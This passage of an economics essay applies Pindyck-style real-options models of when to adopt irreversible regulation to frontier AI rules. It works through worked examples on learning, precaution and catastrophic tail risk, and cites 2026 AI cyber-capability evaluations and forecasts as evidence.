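The government does best to adopt the rule once damage reaches $32, twice the $16 at which the rule would first pass a cost-benefit test. If damage starts at $20 and has no trend, it has a 62.5% chance of ever reaching $32. So there is a 37.5% chance that the government never adopts the rule, even though the rule has a positive NPV today.

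The discount in the third column is (20 / trigger)^γ, where γ depends on the interest rate and the volatility. When damage has no trend,

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

With r = 0.04 and σ = 0.2, γ is exactly 2. Raising the trigger by 1% lowers the discount factor by about γ%, and it raises the net benefit by a percentage equal to 100 × benefit / (benefit − K) divided by 100. At the best trigger these two effects cancel, so γ = benefit / (benefit − K). Rearranging gives Pindyck's result:

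Adoption threshold = γ / (γ − 1) × cost-benefit threshold

Here the multiplier is 2 / (2 − 1) = 2. The government should wait until the rule's expected benefits reach $4 billion, double its cost.

The next table shows how the threshold responds to volatility (σ), the interest rate (r) and the decay rate (δ). The cost-benefit threshold is the damage per ton at which the NPV is zero.

| σ | r | δ | Cost-benefit threshold | Multiplier | Adoption threshold |
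|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 2% | $16.00 | 2.00 | $32.00 |
| 0.4 | 4% | 2% | $16.00 | 3.73 | $59.71 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 2% | $16.00 | 9.90 | $158.38 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 2% | $5.33 | 2.62 | $13.96 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 2% | $53.33 | 1.64 | $87.48 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0% | $10.67 | 2.00 | $21.33 |

Volatility (σ) affects the threshold for regulating only through the multiplier. When damage swings widely, a government that waits is more likely to see it fall and gains more if it does. A higher interest rate raises the cost-benefit threshold because future harm counts for less. It also lowers the multiplier by making the government less patient, but the first effect is much larger. Pindyck notes that disputes about environmental policy often concentrate on the interest rate. Around the values in the example, changing the interest rate by one percentage point moves the threshold for regulating about as much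 as changing σ by 0.1. Since σ has a much wider plausible range, he thinks economists have neglected the more uncertain number.

The decay rate does not affect the multiplier. Even if the pollutant never decays, the threshold is $21.33, so a government facing damage of $20 should still wait, although adopting the rule now has an NPV of $1.75 billion. Permanence matters only because it raises the present value of the harm.

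Pindyck explains that adopting the rule commits society to lower emissions for the whole future, while a short delay adds only that period's emissions and lets the government reconsider afterward. Because of this asymmetry, greater uncertainty always means longer delay in his model.

Framstad (2011), in *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, proved that Pindyck's solution is right when damage rises in proportion to the stock of pollutant, as in the $32 example, but wrong when damage rises with the square of the stock. Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011), in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, traced the mistake to a subtle error in the derivation and solved the problems numerically.

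### Which irreversibility prevails

Other economists have changed one or two features of Pindyck's model and found that more uncertainty can be a reason to hurry. Pindyck had also studied uncertainty about the stock of pollutant, keeping the damage function fixed. In that version, a government facing no uncertainty should act when the stock reaches 10.67 million tons, and the threshold rises to 25.75 million at the highest volatility he tried. Saphores (2002), in *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, noticed that Pindyck's equations allow the stock to fall below zero, which is impossible. With a floor at zero, the threshold at the same volatility is 18.5 million tons, and it never exceeds 21.33 million however great the uncertainty. The government should still wait, but not as long as Pindyck had estimated.

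Saphores then let the random swings grow in proportion to the stock of pollution. This is plausible for the climate, where higher concentrations of greenhouse gases may bring more extreme weather. When uncertainty is high enough, the threshold falls to zero and the government should cut emissions immediately. In Pindyck's version, the swings add the same expected damage with or without the rule, so they don't affect the comparison. Cutting emissions in Saphores's version also makes the swings smaller, so the rule becomes more valuable as volatility rises, while its cost stays the same.

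At low uncertainty, the threshold in this second version can rise or fall, depending on the interest rate, the decay rate and the cost of the rule. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reached a similar conclusion with two related models, finding "no simple irreversibility effect" when both kinds are present.

The two sources of uncertainty may also be related. According to *On the Role of Uncertainty in Timing Environmental Policies*, greater volatility speeds up adoption when the stock of pollutant and its economic cost tend to rise together, and delays it when they tend to move in opposite directions. One likely reason is that total harm is the stock times the damage per ton, so when high pollution tends to coincide with high damage per ton, average harm is greater than the separate averages suggest.

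*Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) is the most direct attempt to see which irreversibility is stronger. Pommeret and Prieur object that permanent damage creates no option value in Pindyck's models, so only one of the two irreversibilities has its full effect. In their model, a country chooses how much to pollute and when to pay for a one-off clean-up. Emissions can never be negative, so a country that has polluted too much cannot simply take the pollution back. Polluting and paying for the clean-up therefore each use up an option.

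The model is calibrated to climate change, with a clean-up cost of $27.28 per ton of carbon dioxide taken from a model by William Nordhaus. At that cost, the country should pollute less than it would if it ignored both irreversibilities. The two effects cancel at a cost of about $10 a ton, and below that the country should pollute more, because a country that can clean up cheaply later has less reason to be careful now.

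Their result concerns only how much the country should pollute before it adopts the policy. The threshold for adopting the policy still rises with uncertainty, as in Pindyck's model, so the country should pollute less in the meantime but also be slower to pay for the clean-up. The paper's introduction and conclusion attribute the lower pollution to the irreversibility of the policy, but its discussion of the numbers makes clear that the irreversibility of pollution is responsible.

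Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, write that sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage, and re-examine that finding for damage that becomes irreversible once it passes an unknown tipping point. Their earlier conference paper, *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (2014), applied the idea to Asian carp, invasive fish spreading north from the Mississippi towards the Great Lakes. Once the carp are established in the lakes, they are probably impossible to eradicate. If the economic threshold for paying for barriers comes after that point, a government that follows the model's rule and waits for the threshold will always act too late to prevent the irreversible damage.

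None of these calibrations transfers to frontier AI, because they use costs and decay rates for pollutants and nobody has comparable figures for AI rules. They do show that the direction of the effect depends on how the modeller describes the harm.

### The assumptions behind the case for waiting

Pindyck derives his $32 threshold by assuming that the rule's whole cost is sunk and that the government can never repeal it. He says this assumption may be extreme but thinks it fits much environmental policy. He found that if the government could recover 90% of the cost by repealing the rule after ten years, acting now would be better in his two-period example.

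In the model, damage grows smoothly. Each additional ton does a little more harm, and each additional year of waiting costs about as much as the last. Some AI harms also build up gradually. Losses from AI-assisted fraud, for example, grow month by month, so a legislature that waits another six months can roughly estimate what the delay will cost. The harm from releasing a dangerous pathogen doesn't build up this way. Pindyck (2006) acknowledged in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that most environmental problems also involve highly nonlinear damage.

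After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress required new oil tankers to have double hulls and ordered owners to refit or retire the old ones by 2015. *Double Hull Phase-In in the Maritime Industry* (Dikos and Sgouridis, 2007) criticises the law for prescribing a single design, which discouraged shipbuilders from developing designs that might have been safer and cheaper. This cost doesn't appear in anyone's accounts, and repealing the law would not quickly recover it. But the paper also reports that 3% of tanker accidents account for 95% of the oil spilled in accidents. When Dikos and Sgouridis added sudden, extreme events to Pindyck's model, they found that a government should act earlier than his version recommends.

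The model also assumes that the government receives news continuously, knows today's damage per ton exactly, and is uncertain only about the future. Pablo Garcia, in a working paper for Luxembourg's central bank, calls this a strong assumption. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) relaxes part of it by making the government learn how the costs of pollution are changing, but the evidence still comes in steadily as costs unfold. A legislature concerned about AI-assisted weapons cannot track the current level of danger this way. It sees only test results, which may understate what a model can do, and whether a disaster has happened yet. A trigger is of little use if the government can't tell whether damage has reached it.

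Finally, the model assumes that a late rule still works. A government that waits ten years can adopt the same rule for the same $2 billion, and the rule stops all emissions from that day on. For AI, this would mean that a legislature can still impose audits after developers have grown richer, and can still control models whose weights are already public. Pindyck's two-period example favours waiting by a small margin. Waiting is worth $587 million if the government is certain it can act later, but if there is more than about a 15% chance that the rule will be unavailable or useless in ten years, that value drops below $500 million and the government should adopt the rule now.

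## When the prospect of better information calls for more caution

The valley planner and Pindyck's government both gained by waiting because they expected to learn more. Economists have generalised Henry's irreversibility effect to all such decisions, claiming that someone who expects to learn more should keep more options open now than someone who doesn't. The claim compares two people who are equally uncertain today and differ only in how much they will know at the next decision.

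Karp and Zhang (2006) remark in *Regulation with anticipated learning about environmental damages* that both sides of the climate policy debate cite the prospect of learning in support of their position. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, so perhaps countries should cut emissions until scientists know more. Power plants also last a long time, so perhaps countries should not replace them until then.

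### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out when the prospect of better information calls for more caution. In the model, a person chooses x₁, receives some news, and then chooses x₂. Let p be the person's probabilities after the news. Better information spreads p more widely around the probabilities held beforehand. A worthless survey leaves a 50% belief at 50%, while a perfect one moves it to 0% or 100%.

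Let J(x₁, p) be the best expected payoff still available once x₁ is fixed and the news is in. Epstein's condition concerns ∂J/∂x₁, the gain from choosing a slightly higher x₁:

If ∂J(x₁, p)/∂x₁ is convex in p, then x₁ with more information ≥ x₁ with less information.

A convex graph bends upwards, so spreading p out raises the average gain. If the graph bends downwards, the inequality reverses. If it bends upwards in some places and downwards in others, better information can raise or lower x₁, depending on what the news is about.

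In the valley example, let x₁ be the share of land left undeveloped and p the probability that the useful plant exists. In the second period, the untouched valley is worth 10 + 100p and a dam is worth 65. Since the planner can still build the dam, the gain from having left the land alone is max(0, 100p − 55). This gain is zero up to p = 55% and then rises linearly, so it is convex in p. Without news, p stays at 50% and the gain is 0. Perfect news moves p to 0 or 100%, so the gain is 0 or 45 and averages 22.5, which is the quasi-option value found earlier.

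Epstein proves the same result for a planner who can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. The better the expected information, the less the planner should pave now. The information matters only if some possible messages would lead the planner to pave more later and others would not.

The claim fails in Epstein's example about saving. A person divides wealth over three periods and learns something about the return on savings before deciding how much to save the second time. Saving keeps options open, because nobody can get back money they have spent. Someone who expects to learn therefore has a reason to save more, so they can exploit a high return. But the prospect of information also makes the future look better, which is a reason to spend more now.

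The balance depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how much a person dislikes gambling with a share of their wealth. At a coefficient of 1, a person is indifferent between keeping their wealth and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it. Above 1, they refuse the gamble. Epstein found that better information raises saving if the coefficient is below 1, lowers it above 1, and has no effect at 1.

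### Why a polluter who expects news may pollute more

Suppose a country emits a gas in two periods. Emitting x tons in a period earns 12x − x²/2, so each extra ton earns less than the one before. The gas never decays, and at the end the total stock of S tons does damage of G × S²/2. G is either 0 or 2, with equal odds.

A country that expects no news uses the average, G = 1, and emits 4 tons in each period, where the last ton earns 8 and does damage of 8. A country that will learn G before the second period should emit 6 tons now, then 12 more if the gas proves harmless and none if it proves harmful. The last ton it emits now earns 6 and does damage of either 0 or 12, an average of 6.

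Faster learning has therefore raised present emissions by half. The country can emit more now because it can react to bad news. If the gas is harmful, the country ends up with a stock of 6 tons, compared with 8 tons for the country without news.

Being unable to take emissions back makes the country more careful, but not enough to reverse the result. Suppose G is 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0. The average is still 1, so a country that expects no news still emits 4 tons. A country that expects news would emit 10 tons now if it could remove gas from the air at a rising cost per ton. If it cannot remove gas, it should emit 6. Irreversibility cuts its emissions by 4 tons, but it still emits 2 tons more than the country that expects no news.

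In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) proved that even the simplest model of warming meets neither version of Epstein's condition, so his theorem cannot determine whether the prospect of learning calls for more or less caution. The example suggests why. The graph of expected damage from a ton emitted today bends downwards as G rises, because the country cuts back later. Once the country has stopped emitting, it cannot cut further, and the graph turns up more steeply. In the working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph also adapted an empirical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, a government that expected to learn should cut emissions less than one that did not.

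*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) adds the sunk cost of pollution-control equipment to the analysis. A government that expects to learn more may want to emit less, to avoid lasting damage, or to invest less in equipment it may turn out not to need. Which motive is stronger depends on the parameter values, as in Pindyck's models.

Karp and Zhang model a regulator who learns over many periods, with costs and damages that rise with the square of emissions and stocks. In their model, expected learning always lowers today's best level of pollution control. Being able to respond makes bad news less bad and good news more valuable, so the regulator acts like someone with more optimistic beliefs. A regulator who then receives bad news eventually controls pollution more strictly than one who never learns. Karp and Zhang warn that other cost and damage functions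 could change this result.

### Prudence and the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle entered international agreements in the 1980s and 1990s. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) recast this as an economic question by asking whether a society that expects science to progress should do more to prevent harm today than one that does not.

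In their model, a society consumes a good that may prove toxic, and most of what it consumes now will still be toxic later. The answer depends on two properties of the utility function v, which measures how much people value each level of consumption:

Absolute risk aversion: A = −v″/v′

Absolute prudence: P = −v‴/v″

Prudence is the tendency to set more aside when the future becomes riskier, even if it is no worse on average. Expected learning affects a society through both its risk aversion (A) and its prudence (P). The society will use the good more wisely once it has learned more, so it expects to be better off and can consume more now. The strength of this effect depends on A. But its future consumption will also vary more, because it will respond to what it learns, and a prudent society prepares for that by consuming less now. Gollier and colleagues found that learning calls for more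 caution only if P is larger than 2A.

For people with constant relative risk aversion γ, A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption. P is larger than 2A if γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Epstein found the same threshold for saving.

Gollier and colleagues illustrate the result with a good whose toxicity costs either 0.8 or 1.15 units for every unit consumed, with equal odds. A message may arrive before the second period that shifts the odds to 70:30 one way or the other. Society cannot remove toxic material that has already built up. Solving the example gives these amounts of first-period consumption:

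| Relative risk aversion | No news expected | News expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

When γ is 0.5, prudence and irreversibility both favour caution, and expected news cuts consumption by more than four fifths. When γ is 1, irreversibility accounts for the whole reduction. When γ is 2, the two effects oppose each other, and the society that expects news consumes slightly more than one that does not. If it could remove the toxic material, it would consume 4.0.

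Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, and economists need a value of around 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than bonds. Gollier and colleagues call their condition, P > 2A, restrictive but plausible. Outside one convenient family of utility functions, it guarantees more caution only if the risk is small or has just two possible outcomes. In a later book chapter, Gollier and Treich concluded that the advice to preserve flexibility has "a weak economic basis" because of these competing effects.

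Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the claim that the prospect of better information calls for more caution. They argue that it fails in the saving example because people want steady consumption over time, not because they are risk-averse. The usual utility function uses a single number for both preferences. When they simulated preferences that separate the two, learning never reduced saving among people who tolerated uneven consumption, however risk-averse they were.

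They also say that the claim holds when discounted benefits are added up, as in most cost-benefit analysis. This goes too far, because the polluting country above adds up its benefits and has no risk aversion, yet expecting news still leads it to emit more.

### How much learning matters in climate models

Climate models with learning give mixed results. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) simulated the climate and the economy and found no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gases. It also suggested that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. Other well-known models of the 1990s found that learning had little or no effect on policy. Gollier and colleagues point out that many such models set γ at exactly 1, where learning makes no difference unless irreversibility has an effect.

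Karp and Zhang calibrated their model to global warming and found that the prospect of learning more significantly reduces pollution control in the first period. Even a regulator who starts out far too optimistic learns fast enough to keep the stock of greenhouse gases close to its best path. This result is reassuring only if damage grows smoothly enough for the regulator to learn from it in time.

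Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (2008), in *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy*, found that the effect of learning depends strongly on whether the government balances costs against benefits or tries to stay below a fixed temperature. One plausible reason is that a government with a fixed limit cannot accept slightly more warming to reduce costs if bad news arrives late.

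*Optimal Climate Policy When Damages are Unknown* (2020) estimates that learning about climate damage improves welfare by $750 billion, the largest figure in this literature. This is the value of the information, and it does not indicate whether a carbon tax should start higher or lower. Learning raises the expected payoff from 48 to 72 in the pollution example, where the country should emit more, and from 75 to 87.5 in the valley example, where the planner should preserve the land.

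### Which act closes off choices

Whether the prospect of better information favors waiting or acting depends on which choice is irreversible. In the valley example, it was building. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe a case where it is doing nothing. Nutrients from sewage can kill off a lake's trout, and other fish may then take their place and keep the trout from returning even after the water is clean. A government that controls the pollution now can relax the controls later if the lake proves hardier than expected. If it waits, it may have no trout left to protect, so the prospect of learning more is a reason to act now.

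It isn't always obvious which choice is more flexible. Narain and colleagues consider a firm that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm keeps more options open by buying fewer machines. If they can't, it keeps more options open by buying more, because extra workers would be of little use without machines.

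Frontier AI rules differ in the same way. Suppose a legislature expects much better safety tests in two years. It can later lift a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models, but it cannot undo publication, so the prospect of better tests is a reason to impose the ban now. The same prospect is a reason to wait before creating a licensing agency with its own laboratories, because the legislature could not recover the money spent on it.

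The pollution example shows that it also matters how well the legislature could respond to bad news. If a later rule could contain most of the harm from models already in use, expecting better tests is a reason to permit more now, even if some of that harm is permanent. That reason disappears if a later rule could do little to limit the harm.

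## Harm that may arrive before the evidence does

Pindyck's $32 trigger works only if the government can watch damage rise. A legislature worried about an AI-assisted release of an engineered pathogen may get no such warning, because the first clear evidence of the danger may be the disaster itself.

### When waiting is still the better choice

Suppose a legislature can adopt a rule today or at one later date. The danger is real with probability p. If it is real and no rule is in place, it eventually causes a loss with present value L. The rule has a sunk cost K and prevents the whole loss if the legislature adopts it before the harm occurs. By the later date, the legislature will know whether the danger is real. The early-harm probability, q, is the chance that a real danger causes harm before then. The discount factor β applies to a cost paid at the later date.

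Acting now costs K whatever happens. If the legislature waits and the danger isn't real, it pays nothing. If the danger is real but holds off, which has probability p(1 − q), the legislature adopts the rule at the later date and pays βK in today's money. If the danger is real and strikes early, which has probability pq, society suffers the loss. So

Expected cost of waiting = βp(1 − q)K + pqL

Waiting is better if this is less than K, which rearranges to

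K[1 − βp(1 − q)] > pqL

The left side is what the legislature expects to save on the rule by waiting, and the right side is the expected loss from early harm. As the good news principle implies, nearly all of the saving comes from the case where the danger turns out not to be real.

Let K = 1, L = 1,000, p = 2% and β = 0.95. If the unit is a billion dollars, the rule costs $1 billion and the catastrophe costs $1 trillion. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured their real counterparts. The NPV of acting now is 0.02 × 1,000 − 1 = 19, so the rule passes the usual test easily. But if q is 2%, waiting saves 0.98 and risks only 0.4, so the legislature should wait. If q is 10%, waiting saves 0.98 and risks 2, so it should act. The two sides balance at

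q = K(1 − βp) / [p(L − βK)] = 0.981 / 19.981 ≈ 4.9%

A rule can therefore be worth postponing even if its expected benefits are twenty times its cost, provided the harm is very unlikely to come early.

The break-even value of q depends heavily on p and L. Acting now is better whenever q is above the figure in the table.

| Chance that the danger is real (p) | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
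| 0.5% | Always wait | 19.9% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 49.5% | 4.9% | 0.49% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.91% | 0.09% |

When p is small, the table reduces to a rule of thumb that acting now is better if p × q, the chance of a disaster before the later date, is greater than K/L. Discounting hardly matters, because the gain from waiting comes from the chance of never having to pay for the rule, and paying for it later adds almost nothing. Lowering β from 0.95 to 0.5 moves the break-even q in the main example only from 4.91% to 4.95%.

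### Slow learning, weak rules and long delays

The assumption that the legislature will know everything by the later date favours waiting. Suppose instead that only a catastrophe can reveal the danger. A quiet period then says very little. With p at 2% and q at 10%, getting through it without a disaster lowers p only to 1.8%. The legislature would adopt the rule at the later date anyway, so all it gains by waiting is the interest on K. The condition for waiting becomes

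K[1 − β(1 − pq)] > pqL

and the break-even q falls from 4.9% to 0.25%. The case for waiting therefore depends on evidence from some source other than the disaster.

A weak rule has the opposite effect. If the rule would prevent only a tenth of the loss, then only a tenth of L counts. In the main example that leaves 100, and the break-even q rises to about 50%. An advocate can't justify an urgent reporting requirement by citing the size of a pandemic it would do little to stop.

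q also grows with the length of the wait. If a real danger has a 2% chance of striking each year, q is about 4.0% after two years and 5.9% after three. With the other numbers unchanged, the legislature could wait two years for a decisive set of tests but not three.

### Warning signs

Disasters sometimes announce themselves. A small incident or an alarming test result may persuade a legislature to act before the date it had planned. Let h be the chance that a real danger would strike before that date, and s the share of those cases in which a warning comes early enough for the legislature to respond. Then

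q = h(1 − s)

If h is 10%, waiting is better in the main example only if a warning would come in time in just over half of cases or more.

For a warning to come in time, the legislature has to notice it, believe it, pass a law and give companies time to comply before the disaster. If that takes eighteen months, a warning that comes a year ahead doesn't lower q. Warnings can also be false, and a legislature that acts on a false one imposes the costs of an unnecessary rule.

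Fast progress in AI raises q in two ways. More new abilities appear during a given wait, so models are more likely to cross a dangerous threshold before the legislature revisits the subject. The time between the first worrying sign and a model that can do serious damage also shrinks, which lowers s. But fast progress can also produce evidence faster, in which case the legislature should plan a shorter wait. If evidence lags behind, the legislature may have no safe period to wait.

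### What 2026 revealed about speed

Cyberattacks provide the best measurements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders, and AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

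AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In December, two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. The newer of the two successful models needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

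The December result has limits because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network in real time, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, a question that was open in April had an answer by December. A legislature that had planned to revisit the issue in 2028 would have been far behind.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a two-year wait, task length would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cautions that the trend is not a forecast and that the estimates for long tasks rest on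 only six examples. It also says that the two newest models at the time had exceeded both trends.

For cyberattacks, smaller harms seem to come first. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from four companies had reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record rate of software patches. By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none exploited a new kind of weakness, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. A legislature can learn from such a sequence and repair much of the damage afterwards. The chance of a useful warning, s, is probably high for ordinary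 cybercrime, but it may be much lower for a single attack that disables a power grid.

Biology offers fewer small incidents to learn from, but experiments can partly replace them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Advocates of waiting hope for this kind of evidence, and it came without a disaster. It is a reason to lower q for those models and those users. It is less informative about p, because the models dated from mid-2025 and were already about half a year old when the results came out. A trial of that size can also miss a modest effect, and people with more experience might misuse a model too.

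The least certain evidence concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that its forecasts had barely moved (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even the member with the shortest forecast put the odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The group uses this term for AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

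The main cause of the update was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. The group published the update in a hurry and warned of possible errors, and one of its simpler methods gives a date as late as mid-2028. These are also forecasts of ability rather than harm.

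If these forecasts are roughly right, though, they matter for the timing of existing laws. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually everything before 2028, and the audit duty in Illinois doesn't start until January 2028.

### The evidence dilemma

In the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Some of the harms are already documented, and others are uncertain but could be severe. More than 100 experts wrote the report for governments, and it makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* points out.

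The timing condition accounts for both sides of the dilemma. A legislature that acts early wastes K if the danger isn't real. If the danger is real but the measure is ineffective, it incurs K and still suffers most of L. A legislature that waits for conclusive data faces an expected loss of pqL. Stating the dilemma doesn't show which cost is larger, but in many cases one clearly outweighs the other. If p is 10% and L is 10,000 times K, a one-in-a-thousand chance of early harm is enough to justify acting. If p is 0.5% and L is only 100 times K, the legislature should wait however soon the harm might come.

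Demanding conclusive evidence means refusing to act until p is close to 100%. This makes sense only if q is very low or the rule is very expensive. In the main example, the legislature is right to act if q is above 4.9%, even though the danger is 98% likely to be imaginary. It will probably regret the expense, and anyone who later judges the decision by whether the danger proved real will usually think it was a mistake.

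### Weitzman and the size of the worst case

The condition treats L as a single number, but nobody knows how bad an AI disaster could be. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) addresses the same difficulty. Nobody has observed extreme warming, so we can't estimate from data how quickly its probability falls at higher temperatures. Weitzman estimated, very roughly, a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance that it would warm the planet by more than 20°C.

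A distribution has fat tails if the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. Suppose a loss of 100 has a probability of 1%, a loss of 1,000 has 0.1%, a loss of 10,000 has 0.01%, and so on. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite. If each loss were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the losses would add 1, 0.1, 0.01, and so on, for a total of about 1.1.

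Weitzman combined a fat tail with the standard assumption that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected benefit of protecting the future then becomes infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. He did not conclude that society should spend everything on the climate. Analysts can make the answer finite by capping the worst possible loss, but the answer then depends mostly on the cap, about which they know very little. A cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the tail looks more precise than it is.

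The argument fits AI in one respect, because even long records of fraud and software failures contain almost no information about the worst outcomes. Weitzman also recognised that society might learn of a coming disaster and change course, which would weaken his conclusion. Whether it would learn soon enough is the uncertainty that q represents.

### Sunstein's two principles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, treats the two features separately. If a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, he thinks they should pay now for an "option", meaning a measure that keeps the harm preventable. The measure need not be the full rule. Under the timing condition, with K = 1, L = 1,000 and p = 2%, each percentage point taken off q is worth about 0.2. A legislature should therefore pay up to about a fifth of the cost of the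 full rule for a measure that lowers q from 4% to 3%.

For catastrophic harm, Sunstein recommends special precautions against the worst case. People often underestimate the expected loss from a low-probability catastrophe. Politicians also tend to delay when a precaution's costs are immediate and its benefits come years later. In some cases nobody can assign probabilities, so a regulator may reasonably choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

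This last idea is attractive for AI because it needs neither p nor q, but its recommendation depends on which worst case somebody has thought of. Sunstein has also stressed that precautions carry risks of their own. A rule could delay a medical discovery or move development to a less careful country, and an imaginative opponent could describe a catastrophe that follows from either.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

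In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the claim that experts generally agree the risk is above zero and rely on the precautionary principle, which Gollier and colleagues read as a claim about learning. A risk above zero is not enough to satisfy the timing condition, which requires pq to exceed K/L.

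For extinction, however, that is a very low bar. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each gives a loss of $80 quadrillion. If a rule costs $1 billion, acting now is better when the chance of extinction before the later date is above one in 80 million. Hardly anyone could rule that out, for AI or for many other threats. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem with an unarmed mugger who talks a philosopher out of his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. However little the philosopher trusts him, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

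Economists raised a similar objection to Weitzman. William Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, showed that the dismal theorem holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about how much people fear extreme losses. The expected loss therefore need not be infinite, but this doesn't help much with extinction, where a finite loss of $80 quadrillion is enough to cause the same problem.

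A better reply is that society can't pay to avert every catastrophe. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that spending money to prevent one disaster changes how much it is worth spending on the others. Society may do best not to prevent some of them, even if preventing each would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. An AI rule therefore competes with pandemic preparedness and nuclear security for the same resources.

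Another reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but the result then depends on how one divides up time. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of one in 10,000. A risk of one in 1,000 a year is above that cut-off, but the same risk counted month by month is about one in 12,000 and would be treated as zero.

Sunstein's point that precautions carry their own risks is strongest here. If a one-in-80-million chance of disaster justifies the rule, an equally small chance that the rule causes a disaster cancels that justification. Nobody can tell at such odds whether the rule helps or harms, so the calculation gives no guidance.

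The objection is much weaker when the probabilities are larger. In the main example, the legislature should act once pq reaches about one in 1,000. American nuclear regulators guard against smaller risks, aiming to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor core below about one in 10,000 a year. Their engineers can estimate that chance from the failure records of pumps and valves, but anyone who puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 2% is relying on judgement, and another careful person might say 0.02%. At 0.02%, with L at 1,000, the rule would fail even the usual cost-benefit test.

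## Rules that can be repealed or tightened in steps

The calculations so far treat the whole cost of a rule as sunk, but repealing the rule would end its running expenses. The recoverable share, φ, is the fraction of a rule's cost that society gets back by repealing it, including money it no longer has to spend.

Suppose a rule for AI developers costs $1 billion, of which $300 million pays for designing tests and setting up a regulator and $700 million pays for ten years of staff and audits. Repeal after two years saves eight years of running costs, or $560 million. Ignoring interest, φ is 0.56.

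### Pindyck's repeal result

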